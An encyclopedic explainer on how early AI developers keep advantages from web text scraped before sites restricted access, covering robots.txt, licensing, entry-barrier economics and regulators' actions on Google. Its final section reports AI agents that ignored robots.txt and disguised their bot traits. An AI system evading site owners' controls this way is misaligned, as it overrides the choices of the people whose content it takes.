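# Grandfathered data advantages and their effect on AI market concentration and safety competition

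## What is a grandfathered data advantage?

A grandfathered data advantage is the benefit an AI developer keeps from data it collected before websites, courts and lawmakers began to restrict access, and that later developers cannot collect on the same terms. The name comes from law, where grandfathering exempts those who acted before a rule took effect from some or all of its requirements. The data is mostly text from the public web. OpenAI, Google and a few other companies copied a great deal of it while hardly anyone objected. Many of the same pages are now closed to new companies or available for a fee. Economists would call the early developer an incumbent and the later one an entrant, but here the distinction depends on when each gathered its data, regardless of size.

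### How developers gather text

To train a language model, a developer first assembles a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text and other material. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict the next token. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to encode general patterns of language and many facts. The developer then trains the model on much smaller sets of examples to make it a useful assistant.

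A trained model runs without its corpus, so a firm that deletes the files still has what the model learned from them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call data nonrivalrous, meaning that reuse does not diminish the supply. A firm can therefore train later models on the same files.

Corpora on this scale come from crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages, copy them and follow their links to more pages. According to *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a student at MIT wrote the first known crawler in 1993 to measure how fast the web was growing, and AI developers today either run their own crawlers or use a ready-made collection. The largest public collection belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. Researchers filter out duplicates, poor text and personal information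 from its pages to make corpora that anyone can download. One of these, C4, holds text from nearly 16 million web domains, all of it crawled in April 2019.

### How a website can object

A site owner can object through a robots.txt file, through terms of service or through copyright, and the three work quite differently.

A robots.txt file is a plain text file that lists crawlers by name and which parts of the site each may visit. The engineer Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, when crawlers were overloading servers. The formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and states that they "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler that ignores the file still gets the page. *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (Authors Alliance, 2026) endorses one American judge's comparison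 of the file to a "keep off the grass" sign on an open lawn.

A site's terms of service are a contract with its visitors, and they can set conditions that robots.txt cannot express, such as letting researchers but not competitors copy the pages. *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that American courts generally enforce terms that a visitor accepted by clicking a button, but hesitate over terms that are merely posted on the site. Crawlers usually don't click anything, so consent is harder to establish. Chang and He (2025) argue in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* that a firm whose crawler reads the robots.txt file and then takes the pages has accepted an offer by its conduct, so the file alone could bind the firm. They concede that only litigation would settle the point.

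Copyright belongs to whoever wrote the text, who is often not the owner of the site. Assembling a corpus involves copying text, which requires permission unless an exception applies, such as the American doctrine of fair use. According to Ropes & Gray, when Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in 2025, it relied on contract and related claims and made no copyright claim because its users own their posts. A site's terms may also not match its instructions to crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains and found many that forbade crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file to tell crawlers this.

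### From open scraping to paid access

Few owners used any of these means against AI developers until 2023. Longpre and colleagues examined the largest and best-maintained sites in three public corpora. In spring 2023, robots.txt files that fully refused at least one AI-related crawler covered under 3% of the text on these sites. A year later, they covered between 20% and 33%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google published names for their AI crawlers, which let owners refuse those crawlers specifically. The New York Times, CNN and Reuters were among the first to do so, according to *Web Data Diminishes*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

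Since then, refusal has become easier, and more owners ask for money. Cloudflare, which carries roughly a fifth of the world's web traffic, announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that from September it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for sites new to its service. It also planned to pay publishers when their work shapes an AI answer, according to *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have backed a single robots.txt entry, due in early 2027, that lets a site opt out of AI training with all four. Publishers will still depend on the companies' goodwill, as *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) points out.

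### What the early firm keeps

Refusals of this kind affect only future collection. A robots.txt rule applies when a crawler visits an address, so it doesn't stop a firm from using a file it saved in 2021. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, warns site owners that blocking affects only future training and doesn't remove what a model has already learned. An incumbent may therefore keep three things, which together make up the grandfathered data advantage: the copied files, the models it has trained on them and whatever those models can produce, and legal tolerance of the original copying.

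The simplest part of the advantage is the files themselves. Their owner can filter them again with better tools, mix them in new proportions and train every later model on them. The files do become outdated, since a copy made in 2021 contains nothing about 2022. Anyone can also download the three corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited, which consist of pages crawled no later than June 2023, about when the refusals rose sharply. An incumbent has exclusive access only to what its own crawlers gathered beyond the public collections.

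A developer can also benefit from grandfathered data through a model already trained on it. The developer can use that model to write synthetic data (training material produced by a model or program instead of people) or to teach a new model by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that synthetic data gives newcomers little independence, because good output needs a strong model and strong models have so far needed large amounts of real text. The argument is sound, but an entrant need not build the strong model itself. AI companies sell their models' outputs, so rivals can collect them, whether or not the seller's terms allow it. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

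Legal tolerance determines whether the files and models are safe to hold. It may come from a court ruling that the copying was lawful, from a settlement, or from nobody suing. Radsch describes incumbents that amassed unlicensed material while the law was ambiguous and can now present themselves as responsible buyers of licences. Tolerance can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion to settle one case, according to the business news site Quartz. Regulators can also refuse it. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) cites a US Federal Trade Commission order that forbade Amazon from training the algorithms of its Alexa voice assistant on children's data it had wrongly obtained.

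A firm can lose one of these and keep the rest. If a court ordered it to destroy its files but let it keep using its models, it would retain much of the benefit until the models went out of date.

### Advantages that look similar

Large AI companies hold several other kinds of data that newcomers lack, and writers on competition often discuss them all together. Radsch sorts the inputs to generative AI into data from a firm's own services, data it licenses, material from the open web, and synthetic data. A grandfathered advantage consists of the open-web material a firm collected early, plus any synthetic data made from it.

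Platform data gives a company an advantage because it owns the platform, regardless of when it began collecting. Google has its search logs and YouTube, Meta has the posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft has the code on GitHub. Rivals never had free use of Google's search logs, so no later restriction created that gap. Owning a platform can also help a company collect other people's pages. The programmer Willison (2026) complained in July that Google used one crawler name for both its search index and training, so a site that refused training would also disappear from search. The shared opt-out due in 2027 should separate the two uses. While the arrangement lasts, it favours Google because Google runs a search engine, regardless of when it started crawling.

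Data from a firm's own users consists of their conversations with the model, their corrections and their ratings. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an exchange in which people get a free or cheap service and, under the terms of service, let the firm train on what they type. An entrant that wins customers also gets such data, although winning them may be hard.

Licensed data is available to any company that can pay for it. A licence usually gives the buyer access to a collection for a fixed period and leaves the seller free to sell to others, as in Reddit's agreement with Google, worth $60 million a year. Richer companies can buy more data, whether they are incumbents or new entrants.

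One way to tell these apart is to imagine that every website reopened tomorrow, free of charge and legal risk. An entrant could then make up nearly all of a grandfathered advantage by crawling the web, missing only the pages that have since disappeared. It would still lack search logs and customer conversations. Licences for publicly visible text would lose most of their value to everyone. Radsch would object to this separation, since the central claim of *Layered Data, Layered Power* is that a dominant firm's different kinds of data reinforce one another. That objection is fair for anyone measuring a firm's total power, but a government choosing a remedy still needs the distinction, because an order to delete old scraped files would leave Google's search logs untouched.

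### One forum and two firms

Suppose an online home repair forum has 100 million posts in 2021. Its robots.txt file allows all crawlers, and its terms do not mention AI. Firm A's crawler copies every post and never returns. In 2024 the forum rewrites its terms, bars all AI crawlers and starts selling licences. Firm B opens in 2026, when the forum has 160 million posts.

Firm A got 100 million posts for little more than the cost of downloading them. It must pay for the 60 million written since or go without them, while Firm B faces that choice for all 160 million. The grandfathered advantage is therefore the older 100 million posts and the models Firm A has trained on them. This advantage shrinks as the newer posts become more important.

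Firm B may be able to make up for some of the missing data. A public collection such as Common Crawl may include the forum's pages as they stood in 2021, although Firm B would be copying them in 2026, after the forum objected. Firm B could also download an open-weight model whose developer, like Firm A, copied the forum early. Repair manuals and other open text might teach a model the same things. The forum has a better contract claim against a firm that crawls it now than against Firm A, which broke no term that existed in 2021. A user who wrote some of the posts could bring a copyright claim against either firm, and if such claims succeeded against Firm A, it might have to pay for its old copies or delete them.

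### From closed websites to AI safety

The basic worry, described in Marginal Intelligence's newsletter post *Data Acquisition Steeplechase*, is that incumbents will keep benefiting from data they gathered without obstruction before 2023, while obstacles limit new entrants. The argument from this worry to a conclusion about safety has four steps.

| Link | What it asserts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
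| Restriction | Owners and lawmakers have closed valuable text to newcomers | Crawlers ignore the refusals, or most of the useful text stays open |
| Lock-in | Incumbents keep what they took, and entrants cannot get an equivalent | Courts take the old copies away, the missing text adds little, or licences and synthetic data replace it |
| Concentration | The gap keeps entrants out, so a few firms hold most of the market | Computing power, skilled staff or access to customers decide who competes |
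| Effect on safety | Having few developers changes how carefully they build AI and how well governments can control them | Other pressures, such as rivalry between countries, matter more than the number of firms |

Each link can fail independently, so each needs its own evidence. Websites could close almost completely without hurting entrants, if models could learn nearly all the same things from text that remains open. Lock-in could also exist in a market that still has many competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* names early access to limited resources, including data, as a main source of first-mover advantage, but some scholars whom Radsch cites doubt that data will bring lasting dominance, because substitutes exist for much of it. The market could also be concentrated for reasons unrelated to old web pages, in which case changing the rules on data would do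 little to open it.

Unlike with the other links, even the direction of the link to safety is disputed. Fewer competitors might mean less racing, in which developers move faster or take fewer precautions because they fear that a rival will get there first. A government might also find it easier to supervise a handful of companies than fifty. But those companies would face fewer rivals able to win customers by being safer, and would have more money and influence to resist supervision.

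## When does exempting past conduct protect established firms?

Economists have studied exemptions for past conduct mostly in pollution law. Several found that an exemption can keep old equipment running and discourage new investment for decades, while others found little effect. The reasons for the difference help in judging how much early copies of the web protect the firms that hold them.

### Why lawmakers exempt what already exists

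Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviewed American rules that set stricter standards for plants, cars and buildings the later they enter service. He gives several reasons lawmakers like these rules. Pollution controls usually cost less to build into a new plant than to add to an old one, and it seems unfair to change the rules for people who have already invested. Existing plants also have owners who lobby for them, while plants not yet built do not.

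Existing firms may want strict rules. If a pollution standard makes every firm produce less, prices rise and each firm may earn more. Those profits would normally attract new firms, but a tougher standard for newcomers keeps them away. Stavins adds that firms with no plans to expand gain most, since an existing firm's new plants must meet the tougher standard too. A large archive gives an AI developer some of this protection, but the developer still needs fresh text and must collect it under the new rules.

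In the theory of exemptions, a machine needs more maintenance every year, and its owner scraps it when maintenance costs as much as the machine brings in. In a hypothetical example, the machine brings in $10 million a year and maintenance costs $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and so on, so the owner scraps it in year 10. If a rule makes new machines more expensive but exempts existing ones, firms buy fewer new machines, the price of the product rises, and the old machine brings in, say, $12 million a year. The owner then keeps it until year 12. In Stavins's words, the rule gives old machines "a value that cannot be transferred", because an owner who scraps the machine loses the exemption.

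A tougher rule for new machines can temporarily increase pollution if the old ones are dirtier. Stavins reports the economist Gruenspecht's estimates that the emissions limits American regulators set on new cars in 1981 reduced new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years, as people kept their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the limits, but 4.5% lower by 1990. The increase was brief because cars wear out fairly quickly. Stavins expected a worse effect from rules on power plants, which last much longer.

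Old text also loses value with age, but using it doesn't wear it out. A firm can pass on its value by selling a model's output.

### The evidence from coal boilers

The best-studied exemption is in New Source Review, a permit programme that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977. A power company building a large coal boiler had to remove up to 90% of the sulfur dioxide that its fuel would otherwise release, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to strip the gas from the exhaust. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, cite official estimates of $25 million to $150 million for a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler, excluding running costs. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them. Legislators expected these boilers to close at about 30 years old, but more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still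 operating in 2018.

Old boilers differ from new ones in many ways, so their survival alone proves little. Bialek and colleagues therefore compared exempt and regulated boilers while adjusting for age, size, the sulfur content of the coal, local demand for electricity and other pollution rules. To do this, they assembled a dataset of state sulfur limits going back to 1970. The programme also began covering different kinds of boiler at different times, which helped the comparison. For example, a large boiler that a power company built in 1980 needed a scrubber, while a factory's boiler from the same year did not.

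The final version of the same team's study, *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in any given year, a reduction of 60%, and that exempt boilers ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. It estimates the harm from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The harm estimate is by far the least certain of these, since the 2022 version put it as high as $65 billion, while the estimated effects on retirement and running hours grew between the two versions.

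Other studies found less evidence that exemptions keep old plants and equipment in use. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, another study of New Source Review, reports only suggestive evidence that coal plants lasted longer, and only where environmental rules were strictest. It also finds that the threat of enforcement reduced capital spending at old plants but had no discernible effect on their operating costs or fuel efficiency. In printing and paint manufacturing, the economist Levinson found no significant difference in the age of equipment between states with and without exemptions.

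In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) modelled how power plant owners decide when to replace a boiler, what fuel to use and whether to add a scrubber, and fitted the model to American data from 1985 to 1995. In his simulations, tightening the standard for new boilers while exempting existing ones reduced investment in new boilers. Emissions did not rise, because the boilers that owners decided against were mostly coal-fired, and coal is dirtier than oil or gas. Heutel nonetheless estimates that if Congress had ended the exemption in 1985, power plants would have emitted 60% less sulfur dioxide in 1995.

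The evidence is fairly strong that an exemption can prolong the use of expensive, long-lived equipment, but it is weaker for other industries. An exemption is also worth less when other rules still apply. Bialek and colleagues found a smaller advantage where states had set their own strict sulfur limits. These studies measured how long boilers survived, which does not show that exempt firms gained market share, because a company with old boilers could also build new ones.

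### Two meanings of a barrier to entry

Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry. George Stigler defined it as a cost that firms entering an industry must bear but firms already there do not. Joe Bain defined it by its effect, as the extent to which established firms can keep prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms.

American courts have used both definitions. McAfee and Mialon's *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (2004) describes a 1984 case against AT&T in which the court treated the need for a large investment as a barrier. That fits Bain's definition, but Stigler would have objected that AT&T had needed to invest too. Two years later, another court used Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

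A grandfathered data advantage is almost automatically a barrier in Stigler's sense, because entrants must pay for text that the incumbent took for free. It is also a barrier in Bain's sense if the cost is large enough to keep entrants out. Computing power is not a barrier in Stigler's sense, because every developer has to pay for it, but the expense could still protect the firms that have already paid.

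Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, uses a small model to show why the difference matters. One incumbent faces several possible entrants, each of which would have to pay an unrecoverable one-off cost F to enter. Production itself costs nothing. Demand is 1 − P, where P is the price, and each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given. If N firms enter, each firm in the market earns 1/(N + 2)² before entry costs. A first entrant therefore comes in only if F is below 1/9, and a second only if F is below 1/16.

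Those conditions do not include what the incumbent once paid. A monopolist may therefore be safe from competition even if it paid as much as an entrant would, or face competition even if it paid nothing. Schmalensee concludes that competition authorities should look at the entrant's cost and ignore how it differs from the incumbent's. For AI, this means the price of text today matters more than how cheaply OpenAI or Google collected it in 2019.

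### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent can also help create the costs its rivals face. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out its competitors and recovers the money only if they leave. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if all of them survive, because firms with higher costs produce less and the dominant firm can then charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

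The strategy is profitable if, at the dominant firm's original output, it raises the price the firm can charge by more than the firm's average cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new rule adds $3 per unit to small firms' costs and $1 per unit to the dominant firm's, and the market price rises by $2. The dominant firm then earns an extra $1 per unit. If customers would rather go without the product than pay more, the price barely rises and the dominant firm's profit falls.

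A developer with a large archive could raise its rivals' costs by supporting compulsory licences for training data. If past collection were exempt, the developer would pay only for new text, while an entrant would pay for both old and new. The developer could also bid up the price of licences. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) analyses a similar tactic, the "overbuying" of inputs. But a fixed-sum licence costs the same however many customers a developer serves, so it would discourage rivals from entering without making those already in the market charge more.

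Critics doubt that firms do this often. An article from the Cato Institute argued that such theories are no more valid than the predatory pricing stories that economists had widely discarded. The dispute matters less for a grandfathered data advantage, because website owners closed their pages for their own reasons and an entrant pays the same whether or not an incumbent encouraged them.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

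The closest evidence on rules about data comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) studied vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. These vendors often receive visitors' personal data, a practice the law made riskier. The researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites just before enforcement began and 13 more times that year, each time appearing to be a visitor from France.

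Within a week, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4. Small vendors lost the most. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with an index that sums the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

| Vendors | Before the deadline | One week after | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | +17% | +1% |
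| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25% | +6% |

The scores are low partly because sites use many vendors at once. Google and Facebook account for the increase, and among all other vendors the index fell by 6%. Sites that had used Google's advertising platform alongside a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Three quarters of the fall in vendor numbers happened within days of the deadline, which is convincing evidence that the law caused the initial drop. The later recovery is harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because the law also covered foreign sites that targeted Europeans. Vendor use had also been growing before the law took effect, and some sites may have stopped worrying about enforcement because regulators issued few fines in 2018.

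GDPR applied to Google and new vendors alike, with no exemption for having started early. Google still gained because websites preferred to keep the largest suppliers. A data rule can therefore favour large firms without any grandfathering. If the AI market became more concentrated after websites restricted scraping, that alone would not show that copies collected earlier were the cause.

### A small model of the entrant's cost

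Suppose an incumbent holds an archive of old text that an entrant lacks. The entrant can license the same text at a price L, or obtain a substitute, such as synthetic data, at a price S. It can also go without, and lose the extra profit that the text would have brought it in competition with the incumbent. That loss is V today and shrinks by a fraction d each year as the text goes out of date, so after t years it is V(1 − d)^t. A sensible entrant chooses the cheapest of the three:

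extra cost = the smallest of L, S and V(1 − d)^t

All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose V is $800 million, d is 0.3, L is $500 million and S is $250 million. The entrant expects a profit of $200 million before data costs, whichever year it enters.

| Years from now | Remaining value of old text | Cheapest choice | Extra cost | Profit after data costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800m | Substitute | $250m | −$50m |
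| 1 | $560m | Substitute | $250m | −$50m |
| 2 | $392m | Substitute | $250m | −$50m |
| 3 | $274m | Substitute | $250m | −$50m |
| 4 | $192m | Go without | $192m | $8m |
| 5 | $134m | Go without | $134m | $66m |

The entrant waits four years to enter, by which time the old text has lost so much value that the entrant can manage without it. The entrant never buys the licence, and cutting the price from $500 million to $300 million would not change that, since the substitute would still be cheaper.

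Other changes affect the timing of entry more. The entrant would come in at once if the substitute cost $150 million, or if the old text had initially been worth only $150 million. It would wait 14 years if the text lost 10% of its value each year instead of 30%.

In this example the archive delays competition without preventing it. Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers To Entry Are Barriers To Understanding*, criticises the usual definitions of a barrier for leaving out time. McAfee and Mialon address this by adding a category for costs that delay entry and so leave society worse off. In four years the incumbent could win customers who later find it troublesome to switch, in which case a temporary data advantage would have a lasting effect. The model leaves this out, keeps L and S fixed, and doesn't let the entrant license a small part of the archive, which might be all it needs.

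In the model, a settlement that the incumbent has already paid does not help the entrant. Suppose the incumbent once paid authors $300 million to settle a claim over the archive and may go on using it. The payment reduces the profit the incumbent has made from the text, but the entrant's extra cost is still $250 million. By Stigler's measure the barrier is gone, since the incumbent has now paid more than the entrant would. The entrant still expects to lose $50 million, so it stays out, as Schmalensee's argument implies. Anthropic's settlement with authors is a real payment of this kind.

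A settlement could still affect competition by leaving the incumbent short of cash or by encouraging other rights holders to ask entrants for more. Unlike a single payment, a royalty on each future sale would raise the incumbent's ongoing costs and probably its prices, leaving more room for a competitor.

### Four conditions for lock-in

For early data to protect incumbents for long, four things must be true together:

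- The old copies stay usable. If a court made the incumbent delete its archive and the models trained on it, an entrant could go without the text and still compete on equal terms.
- The copies matter to performance. If a model can learn nearly the same things from text that is still open, V is small from the start.
- The copies age slowly. When d is high, an entrant need only wait.
- No cheap replacement exists. Both L and S must be high, since an entrant needs only one affordable option.

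Even then, the result depends on how much the entrant expects to earn. Suppose there were no substitute and the licence cost the full $500 million. A developer expecting $600 million before data costs would pay and enter at once, while one expecting $200 million would still wait four years. The same archive could therefore keep out firms with modest plans but hardly slow a competitor aiming at the whole market.

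## How far has the web closed, and to whom?

The usual baseline is the Data Provenance Initiative's 2024 audit of 14,000 web domains (Longpre et al.). Its summary gives three figures for how much of C4 had become restricted (5%, 28% and 45%), each measuring something different.

### Three figures from one audit

Longpre and colleagues drew two samples of web domains from three similar public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The first combined the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each corpus, about 3,950 after removing duplicates. The second contained 10,000 domains picked at random from the 10 million that appear in all three corpora. They used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, to trace robots.txt files and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

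| Restricted share | What counts as a restriction | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The site's robots.txt file fully refuses a crawler from at least one of seven organisations | All text in C4 |
| 28% | The same | Text from C4's 2,000 largest domains |
| 45% | The site's terms forbid crawling or use for AI | All text in C4 |

The first two figures differ because large sites refuse much more often. A restrictive robots.txt file appeared on 26.5% of the largest domains but only 3.4% of the random ones. Half of the largest domains were news sites, while the random sample was mostly blogs, shops, and organisational and personal websites. The largest domains also hold only a small part of the corpus. If the other sites had closed 3.4% of their text, the top 2,000 would need to hold only about 7% of C4 for the total to be 5%.

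By April 2024, developers had therefore lost little if they mainly wanted a large quantity of text, but a great deal if they wanted current journalism. Among the largest domains, those with a full refusal held nearly 45% of the news text, up from 3% a year earlier.

The 45% figure for terms of service is less precise, since the audit's detailed estimate for C4 is 43%, plus or minus 15 percentage points. It also overstates how much changed. Across the three corpora, restrictive terms had grown by 26% to 53% in the previous year, so roughly 65% to 80% of the text under such terms in 2024 was probably already under them in 2023. Most crawlers ignore terms of service, and the early firms' crawlers copied many of these pages anyway. An entrant faces more of these terms than the incumbents did, but the difference is much smaller than 45% of the web.

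### Which sites refuse now

Most later surveys count websites instead of text, so they cannot directly update the 5% or the 28%. One of the most detailed, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), used robots.txt files fetched in September 2025 from the world's million most-visited sites. It found that 10.6% of these sites, and 25.2% of the top thousand, fully refused GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. Refusal was most common among news and entertainment sites, at over 14%, compared with 9% for education and 4% for shopping.

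Reliable news outlets refuse GPTBot far more often than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at 3,668 outlets assessed by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check. Of those rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. A developer that respects robots.txt can therefore still collect news from almost all of the unreliable outlets but less than half of the reliable ones.

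The Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), part of a yearly survey of millions of websites, found that 4.5% of sites named GPTBot in their robots.txt files, up from 2.9% in 2024. The share naming ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, rose from 1.9% to 3.6%. But a site can name a crawler to allow it as well as to refuse it. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Cloudflare data in which GPTBot is both the AI crawler most often refused by name and the one most often allowed by name.

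Two surveys from 2026 suggest that refusal is still a minority practice. Zyte, which sells web scraping, checked 11,100 landing pages for *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) and found AI crawlers named on 13.7% of them. Two thirds of newspapers named at least five crawlers of any kind. In October 2026, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies. Only 3.2% refused any AI training crawler, and 82% did not mention AI crawlers at all. These companies mostly publish marketing and documentation that they want people to find.

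The surveys are hard to compare because each sampled the web differently. Even the share of sites with a robots.txt file ranges from 56% in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample to 94% of the 12 million sites in Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025). But the surveys all show that most of the web remains open to AI crawlers and that the closed part consists largely of popular sites whose business is publishing.

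### Which crawlers they refuse

The 2024 audit counted a site as restricted if it refused any one of the seven organisations, so no single developer had lost the full 28%. Sites refuse some crawlers far more often than others.

| Crawler or opt-out | Text on C4's largest domains, April 2024 (Longpre and colleagues) | Million most-visited sites, 2025 (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 10.6% |
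| Anthropic | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Google's AI opt-out | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% | not given |
| Google Search | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The two columns measure different things, so a lower number on the right does not mean that sites reopened. Within each column, OpenAI faces the most refusals. Longpre and colleagues suggest that site owners often leave smaller developers off their lists because they have not heard of them or cannot keep the lists current. About 4.5% of sites in the audit refused crawler names that Anthropic said were not its own but did not refuse ClaudeBot.

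Taken literally, these files restrict well-known incumbents more than unknown entrants. Sites haven't yet named a new company's crawler, so robots.txt bars it only where a site refuses every crawler. Zyte found this on only 1.4% of the pages it checked. The entrant would be relying on an oversight that owners could correct once they noticed its crawler, and a site's terms might also forbid the copying. Still, counts of sites that refuse GPTBot are weak evidence that newcomers cannot crawl them.

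Refusals of Common Crawl matter more to entrants because small developers are more likely to depend on a ready-made collection. OpenAI can negotiate with a publisher that blocks its crawler, but no one negotiates on behalf of a public archive's users. Nearly as many sites refuse Common Crawl's crawler as refuse GPTBot. In the 2024 audit, 83.4% of the sites that refused any crawler refused Common Crawl's.

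Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several publishers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, refused AI crawlers in general but admitted OpenAI's because they had licensing agreements with the company.

### Why Google's crawler still gets in

Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, accounted for 39% of search and AI crawler traffic in mid-2025, compared with 11.7% for OpenAI's GPTBot, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. Blocking Googlebot is impractical for most sites, because they would drop out of Google's search results and lose the readers Google sends them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that publishers have "no realistic option but to allow their content to be crawled", as quoted in Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*.

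A site can admit Googlebot and still refuse some AI uses. With a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended, it can tell Google not to use its pages to train models for products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. Willison's complaint about Google's shared crawler therefore applies mainly to AI features within search, such as AI Overviews, which places a generated summary above the usual links, and AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation. Google-Extended did not cover these features, so until 2026 a publisher that wanted to appear in search also had to let Google use its pages in them.

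This advantage does not go out of date as an archive from 2021 does, because Googlebot collects new pages every day, including pages from sites that block Google's rivals.

#### The UK order

In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. The rules for publishers followed on 3 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their pages from both training and "grounding", in which a system looks up pages to support an answer as it writes. Publishers must be able to opt out single pages as well as whole sites, and Google may not lower a site's ranking in ordinary search results for opting out. Google told the regulator it would need nine months to introduce controls for single pages.

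The order protects some of what Google already has. When a publisher opts out, Google need not remove that publisher's text from models already trained on it, and Google told the CMA that removal would not be feasible. Google may also keep using opted-out text that it finds in open datasets. The CMA allowed this because anyone can use those datasets, though many publishers had objected that it would let Google get round their refusal. The CMA also cited Google's "large pre-existing index", which a rival starting today would lack, as one reason why withdrawals would do limited harm to publishers and consumers.

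The CMA rejected a stronger remedy, which would have made Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. Publishers could then have blocked the AI crawler, instead of having to trust Google to handle a page correctly after copying it. Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling crawlers, argues that only separation would make competition fair. Google called separation extreme and disruptive. The CMA accepted that a second crawl of the whole web would cost far more than better controls, partly because even a small cost to each website adds up across Google's index. Some publishers replied that the extra load on their servers would be minor.

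It is uncertain whether publishers will use the new controls. Some respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews are now so prominent that publishers may feel unable to opt out. The CMA has said it may consider payment to publishers if the controls do not give them a fair exchange. Google objected that the order could restrict it more heavily than its closest AI rivals, since the order does not apply to them.

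#### The EU investigation

The order covers what Google shows to users in the UK, but Google said it would offer the controls worldwide, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. The European Commission is now considering whether the controls are good enough. It opened an investigation into Google's AI search features in December 2025 and later sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due on 28 August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*.

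On 29 October, five French publishing and digital marketing groups announced a complaint to the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, which had launched in France in July. The groups have not published the complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The investigation could end in binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

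### Do crawlers obey?

Surveys of robots.txt record what site owners ask for, and the large developers mostly comply. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules as written. Kim and colleagues put test files on their own servers and recorded which bots read and obeyed them. According to Mehri and colleagues' summary of the results, compliance varied with the type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter.

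Other operators have been less careful. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes early AI agents, including PerplexityBot, that disregarded robots.txt and disguised the technical traits that sites use to recognise bots. Newer agents can work through a user's own logged-in browser and so reach pages behind a paywall. Pattison and colleagues want sites to admit agents that act for a real user, and they call the present situation an arms race in which people soon find a way around each new defence.

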